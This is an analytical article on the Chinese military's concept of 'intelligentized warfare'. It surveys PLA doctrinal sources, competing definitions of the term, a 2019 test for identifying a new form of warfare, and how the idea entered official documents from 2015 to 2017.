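# "Intelligentized warfare" in Chinese military writing

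## How the Chinese military writes about future war

Writers in the Chinese military use the term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) for a form of war in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems are the main source of fighting power. They have argued since the mid-2010s that this form is emerging. The idea extends an older Chinese theory of how war changes. It appears in texts that vary widely in authority, from reports to Communist Party congresses to newspaper essays by one or two officers.

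### The army and its theorists

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises China's navy, air force and missile force as well as its ground troops. It serves the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by the Party's leader, Xi Jinping. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), by the political scientist Lim, reports that the commission has normally had seven members since 2017, but that purges had cut it to two by January 2026: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that they were still the only two members in late October.

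The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's main research institute. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes both the AMS and the CMC as sources of operational concepts and doctrine. The National Defense University (NDU) teaches senior officers. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the NDU rebuilt its course for joint commanders around new doctrine in 2021, and in at least one revised course officers must work through three scenarios as a theatre commander.

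Theory carries unusual weight in the PLA because its last major campaign was in 1979, against Vietnam. Burke and colleagues therefore treat the PLA's concepts as the best available indication of how it would fight. According to the Pentagon, the PLA thinks it must accurately predict the nature of future war to design its forces and plans. Much of what its officers write is therefore prediction that has not yet been tested in battle.

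### Which texts carry weight

The top level is what the Party calls its military guiding theory, which Burke and colleagues trace from Marx through Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao to Xi. Each new leader adds to it, and theorists must then revise the military thought below it. Among public documents, Xi's speeches and the reports to the Party congress, which meets every five years, carry this authority. An outsider can tell from a phrase in one of them that the leadership has settled on a direction for the whole military, but these phrases are short and seldom explain how anyone would fight.

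The military strategic guidelines are next in authority. The CMC uses them to state the principles for using force, the threats and conditions to prepare for, and the priorities for planning and modernization. The Pentagon notes that they "are not publicly available", so outsiders piece them together from speeches, white papers and later commentary, and their accounts differ somewhat. The Pentagon describes guidelines from 2014, a large revision in 2019 and a smaller one that "probably" began in late 2022. Burke and colleagues date Xi's guidelines to 2015 and list no later set. Any statement about what the guidelines now contain is an inference, and the Pentagon hedges most of its own statements with "likely" or "probably".

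Defense white papers are the public substitute. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes them partly for foreign governments, and they show the policy that Beijing is willing to state openly. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, a report for the US Army, objected to the 2019 white paper because it portrayed China as only then emerging from the age of mechanization. Thomas called this a "total fabrication" and suspected the old stratagem of appearing weak when strong. The charge probably goes too far, because the white paper was describing the armed forces as a whole, while Thomas was pointing to China's most advanced programmes. Both descriptions could be accurate. The white papers mention military AI only briefly, and China had published no strategy devoted to it when Puranen and Kukkola (2025) surveyed the field in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*. Most of the detail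 therefore has to come from lower-level sources.

The best known of the lower texts is *The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), a title that two institutions use. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and the National Defense University (NDU) published its own in 1999, 2015, 2017 and 2020. Specialists sometimes confuse the two series. Puranen and Kukkola credit the 2013 edition to the NDU, while Burke and colleagues correctly attribute it to the AMS, where 35 scholars wrote it under Major General Shou Xiaosong.

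Western readers also disagree about how authoritative the book is. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, calls the NDU's latest edition "a capstone document" on current strategy in the introduction to its machine translation, *2020 Science of Military Strategy*. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* calls the same book "a core textbook for senior PLA officers". The more modest description fits better, since neither institution's version is official strategy or doctrine. However, CIMSEC's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, an article on the 2013 edition, points out that the drafting process yields something close to a consensus within the PLA. The book is therefore good evidence of what senior officers learn and what a large committee of theorists could agree on, but poor evidence of what the CMC has ordered.

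*China Military Science* (中国军事科学) is the AMS's journal, where officers debate military questions. Thomas likens it to the American *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*. He reviewed more than 400 of its titles and found, for 1999 to 2003, 21 articles on high-tech war, three on active defence (China's long-standing strategy, defensive in its overall aim but often offensive in its operations) and one on People's War, Mao's doctrine of wearing down an invader. He inferred that attention had moved from traditional themes to how to win a contemporary conflict. This is a reasonable way to use the journal, but counting titles measures only attention, and officers may write many articles on a subject because they disagree about it.

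*PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the CMC's own newspaper, and nothing appears in it without authorization. Lim, who searched more than 145,000 of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026, treats them as evidence of which positions the institution has repeatedly authorized and declined to revise, not of what individual officers believe. If a problem never comes up in print, Lim concludes that the institution does not permit itself to state it, though officers may still see it.

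Approval to publish an article also doesn't show that the military has adopted its ideas. The paper's Military Forum page (军事论坛) prints signed theoretical essays. A recent one, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized warfare") (Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, 2026), discusses how commanders will reason when machines sort their information. A day later the paper ran an opinion column, *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track") (Zhang Xicheng, 2026), which compares preparing for such a war to an exam question that troops must race to answer. Editors approved both pieces, but neither is an order, and a call to hurry is weak evidence of what the author's superiors have decided.

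Books and articles by individual officers and academics rank lowest and contain the most detail, including much that does not appear in official texts. For example, official sources place the present in the earliest phase of intelligentization but do not estimate when the process will be complete. The academics Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, cited by Puranen and Kukkola, expect a first phase to peak by 2030 and a second to arrive around the 2050s. Their timetable shows the range of views that Chinese authors can publish, but it is not a PLA schedule.

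The PLA's current doctrine is nearly absent from open sources. In November 2020 the PLA issued the *Chinese People's Liberation Army Joint Operations Outline (Trial)*, but it has not published the text. The Pentagon describes the outline as the capstone of a new generation of doctrine, with dozens of further texts to follow for each theatre, domain and service. The previous generation dates from 1999, and PLA leaders have complained that the system cannot take in lessons as they arise, so doctrine may trail the theoretical literature by many years. Since 2021, PLA writers have placed a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare between the guidelines and the doctrine. Under this concept, a joint force uses networks, big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's system, then combines its forces from every domain against them. Foreign analysts know the concept, like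 the doctrine, mainly through commentary.

### Forms of warfare

The concept that holds this literature together is the form of warfare (战争形态), the dominant type of war in a historical period. Chinese authors usually count four, naming each after its leading technology:

- cold weapons (冷兵器), such as swords and spears
- hot weapons (热兵器), meaning firearms and artillery
- mechanized warfare (机械化战争), with tanks, aircraft and powered warships
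- informatized warfare (信息化战争), with sensors, networks and precision weapons

Intelligentized warfare is the candidate for fifth place.

Western officers also discuss the changing character of war, but in China the leadership of the Party and the PLA defines the main attributes of each form of warfare. According to Puranen and Kukkola, when the CMC draws up strategic guidelines, it decides which form prevails and which direction the main threat comes from. The form then determines the "main style of operations", to which training and tactics must adapt. They say the current guidelines name informatized warfare as the form and the sea to the east and south-east, towards Taiwan and the South China Sea, as the main direction. Declaring a new form of warfare would therefore affect budgets, organisation and careers, which helps to explain why official texts adopt new forms more slowly than essayists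 do.

The Chinese military's writing about future war has Marxist roots. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization", October 2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's statement that once an army uses a technical advance, the advance forces changes in the way of fighting, almost at once and often against the will of commanders. PLA writers have long shortened this to "technology determines tactics". Thomas suggests that "technology determines strategy" would now describe their thinking better, because they expect cyber operations and similar means to win the initiative at the start of a conflict. In 2002, the strategist Li Bingyan used Engels to rebuke other Chinese theorists, who in Li's view had treated war as a battle of wits and neglected science. Li wanted them to combine stratagem with technology.

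Chinese writers on AI draw on Mao as well as Engels, and Mao's emphasis is somewhat different. In 1936 he wrote that military activity leaves room for creativity but always rests on objective material conditions, including politics, the economy and nature. A 2001 article in *China Military Science* cited him for the view that the outcome of a war depends on those conditions on both sides and on how well each side directs the war. A reader of Engels can easily conclude that the army with the newer technology wins, but Mao's writing gives grounds to reply that technology is one condition among several and that command still matters.

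If the form of warfare is an objective fact, an army can only recognise it early or late, which gives the literature its urgent tone. Zhang Xicheng writes that forms of war never evolve at an even pace, and that a single force sometimes drives them abruptly into a new dimension. Zhang and Meng add that every change of form changes how commanders think. Yet the list of forms is less objective than Chinese theorists suppose. Soviet theorists, starting from the same Marxist premises, counted three modern revolutions in military affairs, one of them nuclear, while the usual Chinese sequence has no nuclear stage. Somebody has to decide which technology an age is named after, and with intelligentized warfare Chinese theorists are making that choice before any war has settled the matter.

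### Informatized warfare and the attack on systems

Informatized warfare entered Chinese military thinking after Jiang Zemin and his strategists watched the United States defeat Iraq in 1991. They concluded that networked precision strikes amounted to a revolution in warfare for which China was badly prepared, especially in a conflict over Taiwan. Under new guidelines issued in 1993, the PLA was to prepare for local wars under "high-tech conditions". In 2004 the phrase became local wars "under informatized conditions", and under Xi it became "informatized local wars". Burke and colleagues interpret the last change as a shift from treating information as a condition that an army had to cope with to treating it as the central means of fighting.

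The basic unit in this theory is the operational system (作战体系), the linked sensors, command posts, networks, weapons and support with which a force fights. Chinese theorists hold that the contest between two such systems decides a modern war more than fights between individual tanks or ships do. They want superiority in information, in the air and at sea, and they put information first because the other two depend on it. Burke and colleagues report that PLA researchers would like to hold superiority throughout a campaign but expect, in most cases, to hold it only during critical phases.

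The purpose of an attack changes accordingly. Puranen and Kukkola describe the aim as collapsing or paralysing the enemy's operational system rather than destroying all its forces. The attacker strikes critical nodes such as radars and command posts and disrupts the flow of information between them, using missiles, cyberattacks, jamming or psychological pressure. In an air-defence network, for example, radars find aircraft, a command post assigns targets, data links carry the orders and launchers fire. Destroying the launchers one at a time is slow and expensive. An attacker who destroys the radars and command post and jams the links can leave the crews unable to aim their missiles, even if every launcher is intact.

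Attacking key nodes to disable an enemy's system works only if the system cannot do without a few of them and the attacker can find them. Chinese writers know that the same reasoning applies to their own forces. Zhang and Meng expect a future force to spread judgement across soldiers, drones and command posts at every level, so that if one command post were lost, the others could still carry on a basic cycle of observation and decision.

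Chinese authors call this cycle the OODA loop, a term borrowed from the American officer John Boyd. He described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Informatized warfare mainly speeds up observation, and the Chinese case for AI begins with the claim that decision-making has become the slow step.

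Official terminology still describes future war in terms of the older form, informatized warfare. In late November 2026 *PLA Daily* announced a new edition of the *Junyu* (军语), the military's official glossary, to replace the 2011 edition. *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* ("New words and meanings in the new *Junyu* reflect a clear focus on preparing for war") (Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong, 2026) reports that the compilers changed more than 80 per cent of the contents and added entries such as "saturation attack by unmanned swarms". An AMS expert who worked on the glossary told Kang and Jia that it meets the needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions".

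## What intelligentized warfare means

Chinese military writers broadly agree that in intelligentized warfare AI takes the central place that information networks held in informatized warfare, the previous form. They disagree about how much AI an army must have before the term applies, what the AI must do, and whether the enemy must have it too. The same war can therefore count as intelligentized under one writer's definition and informatized under another's.

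### Competing definitions

One of the shortest definitions appeared in *PLA Daily* in July 2018, when Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the NDU called intelligentized warfare a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods" (translated in Iida, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, 2022). The word "primarily" excludes an army that merely owns some AI, but the definition has no threshold for when AI support becomes primary.

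Later that year, Li Minghai, an associate professor at the NDU, defined intelligentized warfare more fully as integrated war in which forces use intelligent weapons and matching methods on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in the electromagnetic spectrum, in cyberspace and in the cognitive domain (认知域). The cognitive domain covers the perceptions, judgement and will of commanders, troops and populations. A network connects all of this. Iida translates the term for this network as the "Internet of Things", as does Masaaki Yatsuzuka in a 2019 commentary for NIDS, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The Taiwanese military lecturer Xie Youlin (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* ("The Chinese military's understanding of intelligentized war and its lessons"), writes "networked information systems" instead. Both versions describe sensors, weapons and people that share data automatically.

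Li Minghai's definition does not distinguish intelligentized warfare from informatized warfare very clearly. Three Taiwanese officers, Zhuang Guoping, Chen Jinping and Xu Mingjing (2022), compiled definitions from Chinese military publications in *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究* ("A study of mainland China's integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization"). Their entry for informatized warfare also describes an integrated war, in which informatized forces use informatized weapons and fight for control of the air, the sea and information. Li's definition adds the cognitive domain and replaces "informatized" weapons with "intelligent" ones. Nearly all the difference therefore depends on the meaning of "intelligent weapons", which he does not explain.

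Huang, Xu and Yuan, three other Chinese writers, concentrated on what AI does for its users, which they said was to enhance, extend and replace human intelligence. This description covers machines as different as a program that summarises reports for a staff officer, which enhances human intelligence, and a drone that chooses its own target, which replaces it. Their article's title refers to intelligentization rather than war, so they may have been defining the wider process of putting AI into the armed forces.

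Zhuang and colleagues' entry for intelligentized warfare is stricter. They define it as warfare in which both sides rely on AI weapons, such as intelligent missiles, unmanned submarines and military robots, that replace people in combat. For informatized warfare, they require only one side to have an informatized army. Taken literally, their definition of intelligentized warfare oddly excludes a war in which an army of autonomous weapons attacks an opponent that has none.

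Intelligentized warfare is also easily confused with "intelligent operations" (智能化作战), which Xinhua, the state news agency, defined in March 2018 as operations in which technologies with AI at their core are used throughout command, equipment and tactics. China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019) treats these operations and Li Minghai's intelligentized warfare as related concepts. They differ in scale, since an army could conduct a single intelligent operation within a war that was otherwise informatized or even mechanized.

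*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), published by the American research organisation CNA, is the most systematic attempt to find a common definition. It examined 52 articles by Chinese writers from October 2017 to December 2020, 69 per cent of them from *PLA Daily*. It found that the writers shared three core characteristics of intelligentized warfare but no agreed definition, and it summarised the concept as a future battlefield "dominated by AI and autonomy".

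Newspaper essays are short and seldom include careful definitions, so a survey of books and textbooks might have found more agreement. But if the leadership had settled on a definition by the end of 2020, writers in its own newspaper would probably have repeated it.

In its July 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government wrote that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". The same passage lists AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as technologies that armed forces were adopting, but it does not define intelligentized warfare. Yatsuzuka wanted to explain the term to Japanese readers, so he had to use Li Minghai's definition.

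### A break with informatized warfare, or its last stage

Yatsuzuka also remarked in 2019 that the debate had not made clear how the new form differed from the informatized one. Chinese writers had by then drawn the contrast many times, but mostly in slogans. Xie collected several from military newspapers of that year:

| | Mechanized warfare | Informatized warfare | Intelligentized warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
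| Material basis | Engines and fuel | Computers, networks and their software | Large amounts of data and AI algorithms |
| Leading source of power | Firepower and mobility | Information | Intelligence |
| Main approach | Centred on platforms such as tanks and ships | Centred on networks | Centred on cognition |
| How a side wins | The big beat the small | The fast beat the slow | The clever beat the foolish |

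Chinese writers also compare the three forms to parts of a body. Mechanization strengthens the bones and muscles, informatization provides eyes and ears, and intelligentization provides a brain and nerves. The comparison conveys the main claim well, which is that an informatized army can see almost everything but still needs people to interpret what it sees, and AI is supposed to do part of that work. It is less useful for telling two real armies apart, because informatized forces already use software that processes information, and nobody has said how capable the software must be for an army to count as intelligentized.

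Chinese military writers disagree about how to count forms of warfare. Li Minghai treats intelligentized warfare as a new form because each method of production, from handicraft to the information industry, brings its own kind of war. Li Minghai argues that another form must follow once AI takes over calculation from the human brain and becomes the dominant method of production. Li Shijiang and colleagues also expect a break from earlier warfare, but they reason much as Engels did, from new technology to new ways of fighting.

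Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's Army Infantry College, gave a different answer in 2018. They recalled that intelligentized warfare had once been a subcategory of informatized warfare, alongside digital and networked warfare. Its distinguishing feature was the combination of human and machine thinking. Ren and Jing called it the highest form of informatized warfare and said it had "sublated" the rest, a term from Hegel and Marx for absorbing something while going beyond it. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of warfare and its strategic significance"), stayed even closer to the older concept and expected an informatized warfare built from intelligent units.

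Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a position between these camps in 2019. Li reasoned that AI is a kind of information technology, so a war fought with it must be informatized warfare at a higher level. Li thought AI could still change war as much as mechanization, informatization or nuclear weapons did, depending on how it developed. Iida considers this roughly the position most PLA writers could agree on. It is also easier to defend than either alternative, because a technology can develop from earlier ones and still transform how wars are fought, as radios, aircraft and tanks did.

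The computer scientist Wang Huaimin (2024) gives a more elaborate version of the compromise in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑* ("The inner logic of the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization"). He argues that each age produces the technology that overcomes its limits. In his account, the mechanized age produced the computer, which allowed development to continue past the limits of mechanization, and the information age produced AI, which will do the same for informatization. If Wang is right, AI can't be assigned to only one age, because it comes out of the information age and begins the next.

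The PLA's strategic guidelines set the goal of winning informatized wars. They already cover intelligentized warfare if it is only advanced informatized warfare, but they will need rewriting if it is a new form of warfare. The Taiwanese researchers Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, think the PLA may in time change its goal to winning intelligentized wars, or wars "under intelligentized conditions". The second wording would follow precedent, since informatized warfare also entered the guidelines as a set of "conditions".

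### Unmanned weapons and military intelligentization

Intelligentized warfare is distinct from unmanned warfare, although many Chinese essays on it are largely about drones. Zhao Xiangang made this distinction in a November 2018 *PLA Daily* article, cited by Zhuang and colleagues, headlined "Intelligentization is not simply unmanned". An aircraft is unmanned if nobody is on board, but a pilot on the ground may still fly it, watch its camera and decide when to fire, in which case the pilot makes all the judgements. AI can also be used without unmanned equipment, for example in a staffed command post.

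Unmanned and intelligentized warfare overlap where an unmanned machine makes decisions. A *PLA Daily* article of December 2020, translated in the Pekingnology newsletter's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, describes the stages by which drones, boats and ground vehicles become autonomous. People first operate the machine directly, then assist it, then only authorize its actions. After that, the machine acts fully autonomously and finally adapts itself. A remotely piloted drone is at the first stage, however advanced its sensors and missiles.

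Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is a wider term than intelligentized warfare. It is the process of applying AI throughout the armed forces, from weapons to training and logistics. Xie describes a smartwatch that a naval hospital's research institute developed to train soldiers in battlefield rescue. It monitors the wearer's pulse and movement, calls for help by voice and reports where the wounded are. The watch is a small step in military intelligentization, but an army could issue it to every soldier without changing how it fights.

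The Chinese suffix "-ization" (化) implies more than the use of a few such devices. Zhuang and colleagues explain that it implies gradual change, which must spread through every part of a field until the new condition dominates. An army can pursue this process for decades before anyone fights an intelligentized war. In November 2020 Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the CMC, described the PLA's modernization as resting on mechanization, with informatization in the lead and intelligentization as the direction. His formula describes how to build an army and does not imply that a new form of war had arrived.

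### A test for a new form of war

Three officers writing in *PLA Daily* on 20 June 2019 proposed a way to decide when one has. Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi (2019), in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Designing war well by concentrating on its main elements"), identify a form of warfare chiefly by the technology of its main weapons, but compare forms in three respects:

- equipment and technology (装备技术形态)
- the organisation of forces (力量组织形态)
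- the way forces fight (作战运用形态)

A new form of warfare exists once all three have changed in kind, one after another. Wang Ke and colleagues call the change in equipment fundamental and decisive, and regard the changes in organisation and fighting as derived from it.

The history of the tank illustrates the sequence. Britain sent tanks into battle in 1916, but armies at first used them mainly to help infantry across trenches. In the 1930s some armies began to gather them into armoured divisions, which made possible the deep breakthroughs of 1940. Under the 2019 test, mechanized war would have required the divisions and the breakthroughs as well as the tank.

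In 2019, Wang Ke and colleagues saw recent conflicts as a mix of several generations of warfare. They thought that war as a whole was moving towards an advanced stage of informatized warfare and showing increasingly clear intelligent features, but had not yet met their test.

A year later, Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Chinese writers took a close interest. Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the AMS, called the war a textbook example of drone warfare and perhaps "yet another sign" of the coming era of intelligentized warfare. In July 2021 PLA Daily described it as a contest of unmanned and counter-unmanned operations. Azerbaijan used reconnaissance drones, armed drones and explosive "suicide" drones against air defences and ground troops, while Armenia used its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

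The war comes closest to qualifying as intelligentized in its equipment, because drones did much of the destruction that crewed aircraft and artillery would once have done. But much of that destruction came from remotely piloted drones, which still depend on a person's judgement. The case is weaker on organisation, because both sides added drones to their existing infantry, armour and artillery rather than replacing them with a new kind of force.

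The way of fighting did change, and Chinese writers have put numbers on it. In May 2021 PLA Daily listed the time that one OODA loop had taken in successive wars:

| War | Length of one OODA loop |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Close to real time |

The sequence is poor evidence for a new form of warfare, although it appears in an article about intelligentized warfare. The cycle became about 430 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, in the wars from which the PLA derived its idea of informatized warfare. The last step can be explained without AI, because an armed drone carries both its camera and its missile, so nobody has to pass the target's position to another unit. Under the 2019 test, Nagorno-Karabakh was an informatized war with many unmanned weapons,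 and Wu's cautious word "sign" describes it better than any claim that the new form had arrived.

An army that uses AI only to sort intelligence fails the test. Its software scans satellite photographs and drone footage, marks what look like missile launchers and passes the most likely ones to analysts. Officers then choose the targets, and the same brigades fire the same missiles as before. The army's main weapons, which are the most important part of the test, have not changed. Its organisation has hardly changed, though it may need fewer analysts, and it fights in the same way but faster.

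The same army does not meet Li Minghai's definition, which calls for intelligent weapons, but it would plausibly meet Huang, Xu and Yuan's, since the software extends what analysts can do. An author who writes that intelligentized warfare has begun may therefore mean either software like this or weapons that choose their own targets.

The 2019 test is the most useful of these standards because it can give a negative result, but Wang Ke and colleagues set no threshold for a "change in kind", which remains a matter of judgement. The test also works better in hindsight. If organisation and methods change many years after equipment, as they did with the tank, an army that waits for all three to change will recognise the new form of warfare only after someone has won with it.

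### How far off the writers think it is

The timetable of Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng avoids a single date of arrival by dividing intelligentized warfare into three phases. Puranen and Kukkola summarise the scheme, which Hu and Sun published in 2021:

| Phase | Date | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Germinating (萌芽期) | Under way; peaks by 2030 | Handles routine tasks such as intelligence analysis |
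| Developed (发展期) | Emerges around the 2050s | Runs autonomous drones and small swarms, increasingly without a commander's involvement |
| Mature (成熟期) | Undefined distant future | Commands whole formations, and designs and conducts operations independently |

The mature phase requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks.

An army that uses AI only to sort intelligence fails the 2019 test but falls within Hu and Sun's germinating phase. They place autonomous drones and swarms, which are common in descriptions of intelligentized warfare, mostly in the 2050s. In 2021 they could therefore say that intelligentized warfare had begun but that most of its distinctive features were about thirty years away.

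Other authors used more urgent language. In August 2018 *PLA Daily* published He Lei's article "Intelligentized warfare is not far off", and its May 2021 article on the shrinking OODA loop opens by describing the features that intelligentized warfare was already displaying. Authors writing about the PLA's own condition were more restrained. Despite the interest in Nagorno-Karabakh, Wu Zhizhong wrote in 2020 that the PLA's intelligent development had "just started" and that its mechanization and informatization were still insufficient.

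Some of the restraint came from doubts about what computers could do. On the same page of *PLA Daily* as the three-part test, Yang Yaohui wrote that a computer could at that time simulate only 25,000 human neurons, compared with the 100 billion in an adult brain. Yang concluded that computers were still at the level of "primitive society" and that an army would have to become intelligent by connecting many simple machines. The comparison is a bad measure of AI, since a program can recognise a tank or plan a route without simulating biological neurons.

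Hu and Sun's timeline has become dated for a related reason. They tied its last phase to AGI and published it before large language models were widely used, when most people thought AGI was a long way off. The order they predicted, from routine staff work to autonomous weapons to machine command, may prove more accurate than the dates.

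## How the idea entered official documents, 2015 to 2026

China's leaders gradually added AI to their public statements about war. In 2015 they used the Chinese word for "intelligentized" only to describe weapons. In 2017 Xi made military intelligentization a task for the whole PLA, and the government's 2019 defense white paper referred to intelligentized warfare. By July 2026 Xi was calling for an "intelligent military system". Yet no public document names intelligentized warfare as the kind of war the PLA must now prepare to win.

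### Smart weapons in the 2015 white paper

*China's Military Strategy* (2015), the defense white paper that the State Council Information Office published that May, contains almost nothing about AI. It notes that "long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned" weapons were becoming more sophisticated around the world. "Smart" translates 智能化, the word that later documents apply to war itself. The white paper describes the form of warfare as "accelerating its evolution to informationization", the official translators' term for informatization. Puranen and Kukkola write that both this white paper and the 2019 one foresaw a move towards intelligentization, but only the 2019 text supports that reading.

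The white paper also announced new strategic guidelines. Each set of guidelines has a "basic point" for military preparations, a short phrase naming the kind of war that the PLA must be ready to win. In 2015 the phrase became "winning informationized local wars". The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy* counts this as the ninth change of guidelines since 1949 and attributes it partly to an assessment that the form of war had changed. If the leadership adopts intelligentized warfare as the prevailing form, the change should appear in the basic point.

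The 2015 wording meant more networks and more joint operations for the services, and it set them tasks that did not involve AI. The PLA was to win contests between whole systems through information dominance and precision strikes. The air force was to build air and space defences suited to informatized operations, and the missile force, then called the Second Artillery, was to informatize itself and improve its missiles.

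### AlphaGo and the Third Offset

Elsa Kania's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) traces the PLA's early interest in AI to a board game and to the Third Offset, a strategy the US Defense Department launched in 2014 to preserve its military advantage through AI, autonomous machines and closer teamwork between people and machines. On 28 January 2016, *PLA Daily* published Pang Hongliang's article "The intelligentization military revolution starts to dawn", which Kania cites as a sign of how closely Chinese officers had studied the American plans. They had also analysed Deep Green, a 2000s project in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build software that would predict the course of a battle and help a commander compare options.

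In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Kania writes that the match seemed to capture the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels", because influential strategists concluded that a machine could do the kind of complex analysis and planning that war requires. Within weeks *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and its implications for military command.

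According to Kania, PLA thinking on AI owed more to this game than to any war. That describes the excitement fairly, but the discussion began before AlphaGo. Pang's article appeared about six weeks before the match. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed the General Staff's informatization department, had already described China's information revolution as moving through three stages, from digitalization to networks to intelligentization. AlphaGo shifted attention from weapons to command. It was weak evidence about command, because both Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change, while a commander has to decide without knowing where much of the enemy is.

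In August 2016 the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which helps the commission run operations, called on the PLA to use AI and related technologies to advance towards intelligentized command and decision-making. It did so in an article about building a joint command system, published in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. This aim was narrower than preparing for a new form of war, because it concerned only the command system, which the PLA was already building for informatized warfare.

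Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi made a broader claim in March 2017, saying that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization" and that AI would change how units were organised, how they fought and what equipment they used. He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which manages advanced defense research, and was speaking as a delegate to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. His post gives the statement some weight, though heading a research agency also gave him a reason to make new technology sound urgent.

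Much of this early urgency came from the belief that other countries were ahead. Yatsuzuka's NIDS commentary describes a December 2017 *PLA Daily* article that pointed to a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian programme for advanced military robots. Yatsuzuka found that Chinese authors often cited the two countries as precedents, and concluded that China was following a trend set by the United States and Russia.

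### The State Council's AI plan of July 2017

The civilian government published its own plan for AI on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) is a full English translation. One of the plan's purposes, stated in its first paragraph, is "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" (构筑我国人工智能发展的先发优势). Under the principle "Technology-Led", the State Council also calls for breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools that will "accelerate the construction of a first-mover advantage".

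Neither passage mentions war. The AI lead that the State Council had in mind was in research, technology and industry, as its three steps make clear:

| By | Level of Chinese AI | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan |

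The State Council expected the armed forces to benefit from AI. It called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and wanted it to raise "national defense strength". But China still had to build its advantage in AI. According to the plan, although China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents, it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists.

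Only one of the plan's six main tasks concerns the armed forces, and it takes up a single paragraph. It calls for AI to give strong support to "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". "Military deduction" is a literal rendering of a term for wargaming that Yatsuzuka translates as "military simulations". To provide this support, research institutes, universities, companies and arms manufacturers were to coordinate their work, convert civilian technology to military use and vice versa, and share standards and research facilities. Xi had taken charge of a new commission for such military-civil integration in January 2017, so the AI plan extended an existing policy to a new field.

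The paragraph does not specify any weapon, budget or deadline. The State Council could not have ordered the PLA to adopt AI, because the PLA answers to the CMC. The plan mainly committed ministries, local governments and state-funded researchers. It also promised the military more technology to draw on, though the Party would decide how the PLA used it.

The plan also helps explain where the military vocabulary came from. It predicts that the whole economy and society will move "from digitization and networkization to intelligentization", the same three stages that Wang Kebin had used for the military in 2015. Chinese official language uses "intelligentized" for armies as well as for the factories, courts and hospitals that appear in the plan.

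### Xi's call at the 2017 Party congress

Three months later, in his October 2017 report to the 19th Party congress, Xi gave the military its own instruction, 加快军事智能化发展, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The official translators wrote "speed up development of intelligent military" in China Daily's bilingual text. The nine characters appear in the middle of a long sentence about readiness for war. They follow mentions of new types of forces and realistic training, and come just before joint operations based on the "network information system", the PLA's name for the networks that connect its forces.

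Because Party congress reports have the highest authority, the phrase turned what had been an interest of theorists and research officials into a task for every part of the PLA. But Xi set no deadline for it. The report gave the PLA until 2020 to largely complete mechanization and make major progress in informatization, until 2035 to largely complete its modernization, and until the middle of the century to become a world-class military. Xi required the PLA to adopt AI faster, but he did not mention intelligentized warfare or say whether the form of war had changed.

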